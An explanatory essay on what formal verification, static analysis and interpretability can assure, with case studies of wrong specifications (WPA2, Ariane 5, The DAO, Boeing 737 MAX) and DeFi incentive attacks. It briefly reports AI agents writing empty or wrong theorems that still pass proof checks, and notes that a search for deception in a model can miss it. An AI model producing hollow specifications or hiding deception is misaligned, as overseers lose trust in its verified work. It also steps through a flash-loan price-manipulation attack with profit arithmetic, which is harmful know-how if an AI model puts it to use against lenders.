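# AI and software failures caused by incentives and control of inputs, and what verification can assure

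## What verification tools examine and what a proof establishes

Software assurance means finding grounds to trust a program before people depend on it. Much of that work is examining the program itself. Engineers read its source code, run automatic checkers over it, or prove theorems about it. The source code of a modern AI model explains little of its behaviour, which comes from billions of numbers set by training, called weights, so researchers study the weights. The thing being examined is called the artifact, and it can be source code, a compiled program, a contract written as code, or a model's weights. Artifact inspection covers every method that draws its conclusions from the artifact, chiefly formal verification, static analysis and interpretability.

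A deployment is the artifact in use together with its users, operators, inputs, permissions and payments. Some failures arise in the deployment even though the artifact does what its makers built it to do. For example, a lending program may calculate every loan correctly and still lose its depositors' money because a borrower has found a way to move the price that the program reads. An input-control failure is harm that occurs because an untrustworthy party decides what the artifact receives. An incentive failure is harm that occurs because the deployment makes a harmful choice worthwhile for someone free to make it. The lending example is both kinds of failure. How much inspection can do about such harm depends on what its results establish, which differs from tool to tool.

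### Formal verification, static analysis and interpretability

Formal verification starts with an artifact, a precise statement of what it should do (the specification), and a mathematical model of how it runs. It produces a machine-checked proof that the artifact satisfies the specification under stated assumptions. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, whose small core checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It therefore matters little who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes language models well suited to the task, since the checker rejects any invalid step a model invents and the model has to try again.

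A finished proof supports a claim about every input, which testing cannot do. An input of only 100 bytes can take more than 10^240 different values, too many to test. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes a proof as a "for all" claim and a test as a "there exists" claim. A failed test shows that a bug exists. A proof establishes much more, but a mistake anywhere in its foundations can invalidate the whole claim.

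Static analysis automatically checks code for known kinds of error without running it. The analyser takes source code or a compiled program and produces a list of warnings, each identifying a place where, for example, the program may read past the end of an array or use memory it has already released. These are errors in almost any program, so the developer usually doesn't have to write a specification, and the method takes little effort. Some analysers consider every path the program could take, along with some it could not. An empty list from one of these effectively guarantees that the program has no errors of the kind checked, but they also raise false alarms. Many others miss some errors in order to raise fewer false alarms. Either way, the result covers only the kinds of error the analyser checks for, and the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness,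 note that static analysis often targets only the absence of specific classes of programming error.

Interpretability is the study of a trained model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. Researchers examine the model's weights and, usually, its internal activity as it processes chosen inputs. One common method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from that activity, such as whether a sentence is true. Another method changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes. This gives better evidence about causes, because a probe can pick up information that the model carries but never uses. The result is an empirical claim that, on the inputs tested, a particular part of the computation tracked some fact and affected the output in a certain way. Even a well-supported claim of this kind can later meet a counterexample.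 If researchers look for signs of deception in a model and find none, the signs may be absent or the search may have missed them.

### The conditional form of a proof

Every verification result has the form: if the assumptions hold, this artifact has this property. Write E for the assumptions about the environment, P for the artifact and S for the property. The theorem then reads:

E ⇒ for every input x, S(x, P(x))

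The proof establishes that if the environment assumptions E hold, the artifact satisfies the property S. These assumptions are conditions on the world outside the artifact, and the proof does not establish that they hold. It also does not establish that S is the property anyone needed.

A small bank might use the following function, here in the language Python, to let customers take out money.

```
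1   def withdraw(balances, account, amount):
2       if account not in balances:
3           return "refused"
4       if amount <= 0:
5           return "refused"
6       if amount > balances[account]:
7           return "refused"
8       balances[account] = balances[account] - amount
9       pay_out(amount)
10      return "paid"
```

The property to prove is that if no balance is below zero before the call, none is below zero after it. The proof covers each path through the code. A call that ends at line 3, 5 or 7 changes nothing. A call that reaches line 8 has passed the earlier tests, so the amount is above zero and no greater than the balance b. The new balance, b − amount, is therefore at least zero, and no other account has changed. So a bank that starts with no negative balance, and lowers balances only through this function, will never have one, however many withdrawals it makes.

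Even this argument depends on several assumptions about the environment. Amounts must be whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic with fractions includes a special value, "not a number", for which every size comparison is false. An amount with that value would pass the checks on lines 4 and 6, and line 8 would then turn the balance into "not a number" as well. Calls must also run one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests for 100 from an account that holds 100 could both pass line 6 before either reached line 8, and the account would end at −100. Finally, the outside function on line 9, which hands over the money, must not change the balances.

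Granted all that, the theorem is strong. It holds for every account name and every amount, including those that an enemy picks. But a customer of the bank would want to know several things that it does not cover:

- The function never checks who is asking. A thief who names someone else's account receives the money, and the balance stops at zero, exactly as the theorem promises.
- The proof takes the opening balances as given. If another program has credited a deposit that never arrived, the function pays out real money against it.
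- Line 9 may send the money to the wrong person, or send nothing at all, without making any balance negative.
- The bank may hold less cash than the balances add up to, in which case the customers who come last get nothing.
- A swindler may gain by talking an account holder into a withdrawal.

A static analyser would probably not flag a function that lowers an account's balance without checking who called it, since plenty of good programs contain functions without such a check. A programmer could add the check in a line or two and prove a stronger theorem, that only an account's owner can lower its balance. The new proof would still rely on an assumption about the world outside the program, that whoever presents the owner's password is the owner. Specifications can be wrong or too weak, and some theorems cover much more, including the participants' payoffs, but even these stronger theorems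 depend on assumptions about the outside world.

### The trusted computing base

A proof also relies on parts that it does not prove, together called the trusted computing base. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists among these parts the specification, the verification tools (the verifier, the compiler and the build system) and everything the program needs to run, including the operating system and the hardware.

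seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives such a list for a real system. The kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors that the proof takes to be correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that it leaves out. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. Devices that write to memory directly must be absent or well behaved, since one of them could overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so an attacker who infers a secret from how long an operation takes is outside the theorem. The developers do not treat the list as a confession. In their view it cuts the work of trusting the system from many thousands of lines to a few small pieces that a person can review. They add that anyone inclined to worry should worry about these assumptions before worrying about the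 proof checker.

The software that supports a verified program can fail too. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, into the proof assistant Lean in six weeks. The trusted computing base of the result includes the models of C and assembly code, the unverified stages from the preprocessor to the linker, and Lean's compiler and runtime, the code that supports a Lean program while it executes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in that runtime, found by fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib (running it on many machine-generated inputs).

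One way to shrink the trusted computing base is to prove theorems about the compiled program instead of its source code. The compiler then no longer has to be trusted, because any error it introduces is in the code that the proof examines. But the proof also needs a model of the processor and of the operating system's behaviour. Keles considers this approach a real gain but still calls the remaining trusted surface "huge".

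### Where the bugs in verified systems lay

Fonseca and colleagues tested these assumptions in a study, published in 2017, of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each had machine-checked proofs, and the systems ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code and proof. The researchers read the code and the specifications, fuzzed the network and the file system, and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree.

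"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs across three systems, none of them in a protocol. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications.

The shim bugs came from false assumptions. Verdi's server relied on a single network read returning a client's entire request. Networks often deliver a message in pieces, and a partial request could crash the server. Chapar's servers relied on no packet arriving twice, but sent their updates by a method that doesn't guarantee this. A duplicate packet made a server apply an old update again and overwrite newer data. Another Verdi bug let a client hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which made the server answer later requests incorrectly. Two of the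 tool bugs were in a way worse, because they could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

The faulty interface parts were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny share of the trusted computing base. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for those parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They caution that three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and that they may have undercounted faults elsewhere because they concentrated on source code and specifications. Their findings still support the use of proof, because the known bugs they examined in mature systems without proofs included many protocol errors, which the verified systems lacked.

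### Verification by late 2026

Formal verification was rare for decades because it took so much expert work. According to Kleppmann, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of expert work per line of code. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this, and it did within a year.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the formal-methods company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used open-source code. Its fuzz tests are small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to a library while the tester watches for a crash. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the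 researchers automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Anthropic's model Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, including about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML-reading library libexpat, and prepared fixes.

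The claim of "123 verified libraries" is limited to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled Linux environment on RISC-V, an open processor design, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). "No crash" means that the program exits normally, without a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The theorem covers every input within the size limit, so this guarantee holds no matter who supplies the input. But a compression library that returned the wrong file and then exited normally would also satisfy the theorem. Errors of this sort, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A proof needs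 a richer specification to exclude them. The project supplied one in at least one case, as OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format.

The choice of machine also matters. Anthropic and Theorem note that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a different and more complicated system library. Eight days after their announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete program running on x86 with glibc. Code of this kind is harder to reason about. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple library's RISC-V version and 316 in the glibc version that Leip's team had to handle. Their theorem assumes one specific processor, a kernel that does not refuse requests for memory,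 and no outside interference with the process. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved much richer properties of a single piece of software, libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the team of AI agents that did this. One agent wrote specifications under human guidance, and others searched for proofs. A proof counted only if Lean's core accepted it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor model. Two of the properties they proved limit the damage from a break-in. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier conversations,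 and post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes private again once an intruder has lost access to the device.

VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks and found no new flaws in the parts it covered. The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. This is evidence that the specifications have some content, since an empty one would not have ruled out either bug.

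The same article reports the limits listed in the technical write-up. The proofs do not cover group messaging, key generation, the use of one account on several devices, or side channels such as timing and power use. They assume that the underlying cryptographic building blocks are sound. The team did not verify the Android and iPhone apps, and expects the results to apply to them only if they run the protocol code unchanged. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team verified a harness, a small program built around the libsignal library for one-to-one conversations, rather than the whole library.

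A security proof such as this one also assumes, as part of its E, a description of the attacker. It can rule out every attack that the description allows, including many that nobody has thought of. The description doesn't cover someone who reads messages over the user's shoulder or persuades the recipient to pass them on, so the theorem remains true even if they succeed.

Keles concludes from results like these that it is a mistake to say "formally verifying X" instead of "formally verifying X properties of Y". The short form did little harm while verification took years, because researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others reviewed their work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than people can scrutinize that way, and wants every such claim to list what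 its authors proved, did not prove and trusted. Keles thinks the Anthropic and DeepMind announcements both do this.

Keles also doubts that every part of a program has a meaningful definition of correctness. A database is like a car's engine, with a simple interface and behaviour that an engineer can define. A user interface is more like the seat, because people judge it by guidelines, tastes and demands, and no formula defines a good one. Engineers can still prove particular facts about a user interface, but on this view the scope for proof narrows as software gets closer to its users, however easy proofs become to produce.

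## How incentive failures differ from bugs, wrong specifications and bad inputs

People tend to use "bug" for several different causes of software harm, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another. In the strict sense, a bug is code that departs from its specification. A wrong specification omits or misstates what people wanted, so code can satisfy it and still do harm. Input-control failures and incentive failures can happen even when the code and its specification are both right.

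The test for each kind of failure is whether changing one thing and leaving the rest alone would have prevented the harm. The bank's withdrawal function provides an example of each.

| Kind of failure | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Would a correct implementation of the same specification have prevented the harm? | The programmer leaves out line 6, which compares the amount with the balance, and an account falls below zero. |
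| Wrong specification | Would a fuller statement about the artifact's own behaviour have prevented it? | The specification never mentions who is asking, so a thief can name someone else's account. |
| Input-control failure | Would a different controller of the input have prevented it? | A fraudster who can edit the balances credits a deposit that never arrived, and the function pays out against it. |
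| Incentive failure | Would different payoffs have prevented it, with the code untouched? | A swindler talks an account holder into a withdrawal and keeps the money. |

The test for a wrong specification has to rule out rules written with hindsight, such as "never pay the victim of a swindle", that are not about the function's own behaviour. A specification S(x, P(x)) relates what the artifact receives, x, to what it does, P(x), so a fuller specification can exclude a harmful run only if that run differs from every acceptable run in x or P(x). A customer who withdraws 100 for the rent and one who withdraws 100 for a swindler make the same call and get the same result, so a specification that forbids one withdrawal forbids both. The bank could ask what the withdrawal is for, but swindlers coach their victims on what to answer. A password distinguishes most thieves from most owners, so the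 thief in the table is a case of a wrong specification.

The incentive test has the opposite weakness, because the answer is "yes" too easily. Almost any thief would stop if theft didn't pay, including one who exploits an ordinary bug. Calling something an incentive failure is therefore informative only where neither correct code nor a fuller specification would have prevented the harm. The label can still overlap with input control. In the lending program, a better price source would stop the loss, and so would making the price cost more to move than the loan is worth.

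### Correct work on a wrong specification

WPA2 is the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it and the access point agree on a fresh encryption key by exchanging four messages, called the four-way handshake. In 2005 researchers proved that the key stays secret and that each side is who it appears to be. In 2017 the KRACK (key reinstallation) attack let a stranger within radio range read the traffic, even though both proved properties still held.

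A device installs the key when the third message arrives. If the access point gets no reply, it sends that message again, and the device installs the same key again. Each installation resets the counter that numbers the packets. WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter, so after a reset the device uses an old stream a second time. Suppose messages m₁ and m₂ share the stream k, and ⊕ stands for combining two strings bit by bit:

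c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Because the key stream cancels out, anyone who records both encrypted packets and can guess the content of one can work out the content of the other. The attacker only has to block the device's reply and wait for the repeat.

The flaw was in the standard, so a correct implementation would not have helped, and devices that followed the standard faithfully were likely to be vulnerable. A requirement to install each key only once would have helped. The formal models behind the proofs did not define when a device should install the key. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* confirms the diagnosis with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. Models open to KRACK violated none of the security properties that the standard requires, but they did violate an additional property that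 the researchers proposed. The attacker did control the timing of messages, but a radio protocol has to allow for interference from strangers, and background noise alone can trigger a reinstallation.

Repairing the specification took more than adding one line. After discovering KRACK, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) showed in *Release the Kraken* that an attacker could still force some key reinstallations by combining handshake messages with those of a sleep mode. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* describes the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks. The model covers the handshake, the sleep mode and data encryption together. It also lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter, whereas symbolic models traditionally treat encryption as perfect.

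The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, had a similar cause, though no attacker was involved. The unit that measured the rocket's motion ran software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the number became too large to convert, and the unit shut itself down. The backup, running the same software, had just stopped for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

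According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit's supplier was only following its specification, which required the processor to stop after any such error. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. In the notation E ⇒ S, the environment assumption E included a limit on horizontal velocity, which the new rocket exceeded. A proof made for Ariane 4 would have remained valid but would not have applied to Ariane 5. A requirement to keep supplying flight data along the new trajectory would have exposed the fault, and the Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have too. The velocity reading was accurate, no hostile party supplied it, and nobody stood to gain from the crash.

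Many programmers would still call a number that overflows its variable a bug, and an analyser that looks for overflows could have flagged the conversion. But the engineers had already checked for overflows by hand, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They judged that physical limits or a wide margin made the other three safe, and left them unprotected partly to limit the processor's workload. A warning would have led them to the same judgement, and they could have found that it was wrong only by checking it against the trajectory.

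### Wrong specifications when proofs are cheap

Specialists wrote the WPA2 proofs, but AI agents now write far more proofs than specialists ever did, and often write the theorem statements too. In 2025, models had more trouble with the proofs than with the specifications. On *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification 52.3% of the time and a working proof only 4.9% of the time. Proofs then became much easier to get. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) reports that language models' success rate at verifying programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

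*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents state the right theorems. Each agent received a Python program with a short description and some tests, and had to write a version in Lean, state theorems about it and prove them. The researchers compared these theorems with a reference set that human reviewers had approved for that program. Lean accepted every file from OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) as well formed, but their theorems' average match with the reference set was 0.102 and 0.098 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score among the five systems was 0.156.

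These scores are average similarity ratings by a language model, so 0.102 does not mean that a tenth of the theorems were right. That model was Sonnet 4.6, which Claude Code was also running, and the researchers could not rule out that this affected Claude Code's score. An agent that stated a good but different theorem would have scored badly. No human took the test for comparison, and many of the reference theorems lacked finished proofs. The agents had trouble with proofs too. Lean accepts files with marked gaps where proofs should go, and Codex fully proved only about 24% of the theorems it stated. Newer models may do better. Even so, scores this low from agents whose every file passed Lean's checks are good evidence that a file can look finished while stating the wrong thing. Miranda and colleagues consider stating the theorems a bottleneck at least as severe as proving them. They also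 cite work in which Claude Code scored near the maximum on an older benchmark, CLEVER, and in which researchers found errors in benchmark specifications, so even curated specifications can be wrong.

The newsletter post *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) shows how an AI-written specification can be empty. In one project, a rule allowed a file import if the policy permitted unsigned files or the file had a signature. The property to check was that the rule refuses the import if the policy forbids unsigned files and the file has no signature. This follows from the rule's definition, so it would hold however badly the rule served its users. The post also says that experts get much better properties out of the same models, and it warned in March 2026 that its criticism might soon be out of date.

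Making proofs easier to produce reduces the number of bugs in the strict sense, but does less to prevent wrong specifications. So when a verified program does harm, it makes sense to look first for a property missing from its specification, well before blaming incentives.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum, a blockchain that executes programs and has its own currency, ether. In June 2016 someone drained ether worth roughly $60 million from it, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). The contract ran exactly as written. An investor could leave the fund through a function called splitDAO, which moved the investor's share into a new fund, a "child DAO". Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, showed that the function did three things in this order:

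1. It worked out the investor's share from the recorded balance and moved that much ether to the child DAO.
2. It paid the investor any reward due. If the investor was itself a contract, this payment started the contract's code.
3. It set the investor's balance to zero.

The attacker's contract responded to the payment by calling splitDAO again. The recorded balance had not changed yet, so each new call moved the same amount again. Programmers call this re-entrancy. The bank's withdrawal function is safer because it lowers the balance on line 8 before it pays out on line 9. But the theorem about that function, that no balance falls below zero, would have held throughout the theft, because each run of splitDAO ended by setting the balance to zero. It therefore would not have protected The DAO, which needed a theorem that no investor can take out more than their own share.

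Whether this was a bug depends on what the code had to match. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a blog post from the day of the attack, questioned whether it was a hack, because The DAO had no independent specification and hardly any comments in its code, and the attacker had understood the details better than the developers. This doubt is justified under the strict definition of a bug, since there was no written specification for the code to violate.

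Buterin (2016), the creator of Ethereum, took the opposite view two days later in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*. He defined theft from a contract as a difference between implementation and intent. If the code were the intent, every "theft" would be a donation. The University of Waterloo's *Bugs as violations of intents* (2022) likewise defines bugs by intent and uses The DAO as an example. The DAO's intent is not hard to establish because, as Daian points out, its creators already knew the dangerous pattern and had fixed it in an earlier intended update to their code.

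The DAO failure is therefore best classed as a missing specification, though calling it a bug in everyday speech does no harm. A fuller specification of the contract's own behaviour would have ruled out the theft, and setting the balance to zero before making any payment would have prevented it without harming honest investors.

The thief's expected payoff also mattered. The child DAO locked up the stolen ether for about four weeks, and on 20 July 2016 the Ethereum community reversed the theft through a hard fork, a change to the rules of the blockchain. A thief certain of this outcome would have had little reason to attack. Reordering a few lines of code would have prevented the theft, but reversing it took a collective decision about the whole blockchain. Hacking Distributed had warned that such a reversal would send "a terrible message", since people valued these contracts for being harder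 to undo than paper ones.

Buterin's list of contract failures includes The DAO twice, once under re-entrancy and once under "game-theoretic weaknesses" that people might not agree to call bugs. An example in the same post shows where the second group begins. In it, a fund's specification forbids anyone to steal 10,000 ether. The members may have approved a payment of that size for a valuable service, or someone may have manipulated them into approving it. The contract could receive the same votes and make the same payment in both cases, so no statement about its behaviour would distinguish them. Buterin concluded that no theorem can prove "fairness", although theorems can prove narrower guarantees, such as that a trader receives either the requested tokens or a full refund.

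### The Boeing 737 MAX and incentives that shaped the artifact

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It used readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the first flight, until the pilots could not recover.

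The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives enough detail to apply the tests. Whether MCAS had a bug depends on which document counts as the specification. Reliance on one sensor was part of the design, and both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations. But MCAS violated Boeing's own guideline that it should "not interfere with dive recovery". A fuller requirement, that no single false reading may push the nose down, would have ruled out the design. The FAA later imposed a similar requirement. MCAS had to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could fly again, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). No untrustworthy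 party chose the false input, and an aircraft's specification has to allow for sensor failures.

Commercial pressure nevertheless shaped the design. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to avoid delays and extra pilot training. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so the staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

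The evidence supports calling the 737 MAX a failure of incentives only in the sense that incentives led people to build and approve a dangerous aircraft. The aircraft itself still had a flaw to repair. Its software would have been just as dangerous at the next false sensor reading if Boeing's competitor had vanished the day the first aircraft was delivered, and correcting the software would have removed that particular danger even if the competition had continued. With the code unchanged, different incentives could have saved lives only by persuading Boeing or the FAA to ground the fleet after the first crash. The FAA grounded it three days after the second.

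Inspection can catch a fault that incentives introduce into an artifact, and at Boeing it nearly did. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still dependent on a single sensor. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorised employees knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived "undue pressure".

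Incentives can therefore affect the inspectors as well as the designers, and the remedy is an inspector who doesn't depend on the maker. Buterin wanted independent observers to have the tools to check contract code, because developers might hide a loophole on purpose. Volkswagen profited from cheating on emissions, but the cheat was in the code, so an independent inspector could have found it. In the lending program, however, even an independent inspector would find every loan correctly calculated.

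## Profitable attacks on financial contracts that run as written

The lending program that loses money on correctly calculated loans has many real counterparts on blockchains such as Ethereum. Programs there, called smart contracts, hold money and pay it out by rule, without anyone approving the payments. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is made up of exchanges, lenders and investment funds built from these contracts. *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of DeFi security, reports that DeFi held about $700 million at the start of 2020 and more than $150 billion by April 2022.

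Blockchain transactions help attackers because they are atomic, meaning that either all of a transaction's steps take effect or none do. A transaction can contain many steps across several contracts, and if the last one fails, the sender loses only a network fee. This lets a contract offer flash loans, through which anyone can borrow a very large sum without collateral. The borrower has to repay the loan before the same transaction ends, or the blockchain cancels the loan along with everything the borrower did with it.

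### A loan at a price the borrower has moved

On many DeFi exchanges, traders deal with a pool of two assets, and a formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. In a constant-product pool, every trade must leave the amount of one asset multiplied by the amount of the other unchanged, and the price is the ratio of the two. Take a pool that holds 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000 in a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to keep its value at one dollar. The price of a token is then $1. A lending contract accepts these tokens as security, reads their price from the pool, and lends up to 75% of their value. Leaving fees aside, an attack goes like this:

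1. The attacker pays $1,000,000 into the pool. The pool now holds $2,000,000, so it can keep only 500,000 tokens, and the attacker receives the other 500,000.
2. The pool's price is now 2,000,000 / 500,000 = $4.
3. The attacker deposits the 500,000 tokens with the lending contract, which values them at $2,000,000 and lends $1,500,000.
4. The attacker keeps the loan and abandons the tokens.

The attacker has gained $500,000. Traders who can buy the token for $1 elsewhere then sell it to the pool until the price falls back, leaving the lender with tokens worth $500,000 against a loan of $1,500,000. The attacker's profit is half of the lender's $1,000,000 loss, and those traders gain the other half. A proof that the contract never lends more than 75% of the security's value at the pool's price would remain valid throughout the attack.

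If the pool starts with R dollars and the attacker spends D, the price rises by a factor of (1 + D/R)², and the tokens bought are worth D(1 + D/R) at the new price. The contract lends a fraction c of that, so the attack pays when

c · D(1 + D/R) > D, which simplifies to D > R(1/c − 1)

With c at 0.75, the attacker has to spend more than a third of the pool's dollars, which a flash loan can supply. But the attacker can't borrow more than the lending contract holds, so if it holds V dollars, this attack can be profitable only when V > R(1/c − 1). With the pool above, a lending contract is safe from this attack if it holds $300,000 but not if it holds $400,000. An attacker who can also buy tokens for $1 elsewhere does better, so the real limit is lower. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether a contract is over the limit, because V and R change as people deposit and trade.

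### Attacks in one transaction and attacks that take time

Werner and colleagues define exploits by what a contract's designers intended. The designers care about true prices, but the contract has only an estimate of them, such as the price in a pool, and an attacker can profit by making the two differ. In the example, the designers intended every loan to be worth less than its security. This condition holds at the estimated price of $4 but not at the real price of $1.

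The survey then divides exploits by whether they are atomic. A technical exploit is atomic, because the attacker can make all the contract calls in one transaction or in a bundle of transactions that run in a fixed order. It carries almost no risk, since a failed attempt costs only the fee. An economic exploit is not atomic, because it takes several steps and other people can act between them. It requires money up front and can fail. In the broad sense, a system is economically secure if attacking it costs the attacker more than it yields. Werner and colleagues use the term "economic security" more narrowly, for security against attacks that are not atomic.

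The attack on the lender fits into one transaction, because the attacker can take the first $1,000,000 as a flash loan and repay it out of the $1,500,000. It is therefore a technical exploit, although the code has no bug. The survey points out that the same manipulation is no longer a technical exploit if the contract reads a time-weighted average price instead of the latest one.

If the lender averages the pool's price over 30 minutes, a price of $4 that lasts for one transaction hardly affects the average. To recover the $1,000,000, the attacker needs an average above $2.67, so the price has to stay at $4 for almost 17 minutes. A flash loan can't last that long, so the attacker has to risk real money. Anyone who can get tokens for $1 can also sell them to the pool for nearly $4, and the attacker has to buy them all to keep the price up. Even if the attacker holds the price for the full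 30 minutes, each of these extra tokens costs about $4 and secures a loan of only $3. If other traders sell 500,000 of them, the attacker makes no profit.

Averaging raises the cost of an attack but doesn't rule it out. In 2022 someone raised the price of a token issued by the lender Inverse Finance on the exchange Sushiswap, then borrowed against the token one block later, before trading bots could push the price back. A block is the batch of transactions a blockchain adds at one time, so the attacker faced that risk for only a few seconds.

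A tool does need different information to assess technical and economic exploits. Ethereum is deterministic, which means, as *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains, that every computer that runs the same transactions from the same starting state gets the same result. A tool with a copy of the blockchain can therefore simulate an atomic attack and calculate its exact profit. The profit from the slower attack also depends on how traders might respond during those 17 minutes, which a copy of the blockchain doesn't show. To estimate that profit, a tool needs a model of the market, and the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

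An attack can be technical in this sense and still escape a tool that examines one contract at a time. Re-entrancy, the flaw that emptied The DAO, is technical, and static analysers generally detect it easily. The loan attack is also technical, but the fully automatic analysers that Werner and colleagues surveyed would have missed both its fast and its slow form, because they mostly checked each contract in isolation and could not model a sudden change in an outside price. Detecting even the fast form requires a tool that analyses the lender, the pool, the source of the flash loan and their current balances together. Formal tools that compute the profit available from a set of contracts do this, but only for atomic attacks.

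### Harvest, Beanstalk and the record of audits

Harvest, a fund that placed its customers' deposits in other DeFi contracts, lost $33.8 million in October 2020. Investors who deposited the stablecoin USDT received shares, and Harvest used the price of USDT on an exchange called Curve to calculate how many. The attacker used a flash loan to push that price up and deposited 60.6 million USDT, which bought more shares than it should have. The attacker then reversed the trade on Curve, which lowered the price of USDT, and exchanged the same shares for 61.1 million USDT. All of this happened in one transaction.

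That round gained less than 1% of the money deposited. The attack was still worthwhile because a flash loan costs little and an atomic attack can lose the attacker only the fees. A gain that small would hardly justify risking $60 million for a day. Werner and colleagues count 32 repetitions, so the average round must have taken about $1 million.

Attackers can also use borrowed tokens to vote. Many DeFi projects let the holders of a special token vote on changes to the project's code, and some allowed a holder to propose, approve and install a change within one transaction. An attacker could then borrow voting tokens through a flash loan, vote for code that hands over the project's money, and return the tokens before anyone could object. In 2022 an attacker stole from Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, by winning a vote with borrowed tokens. The contracts counted the votes correctly but, as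 in Buterin's example of the manipulated vote, this didn't prevent the attack.

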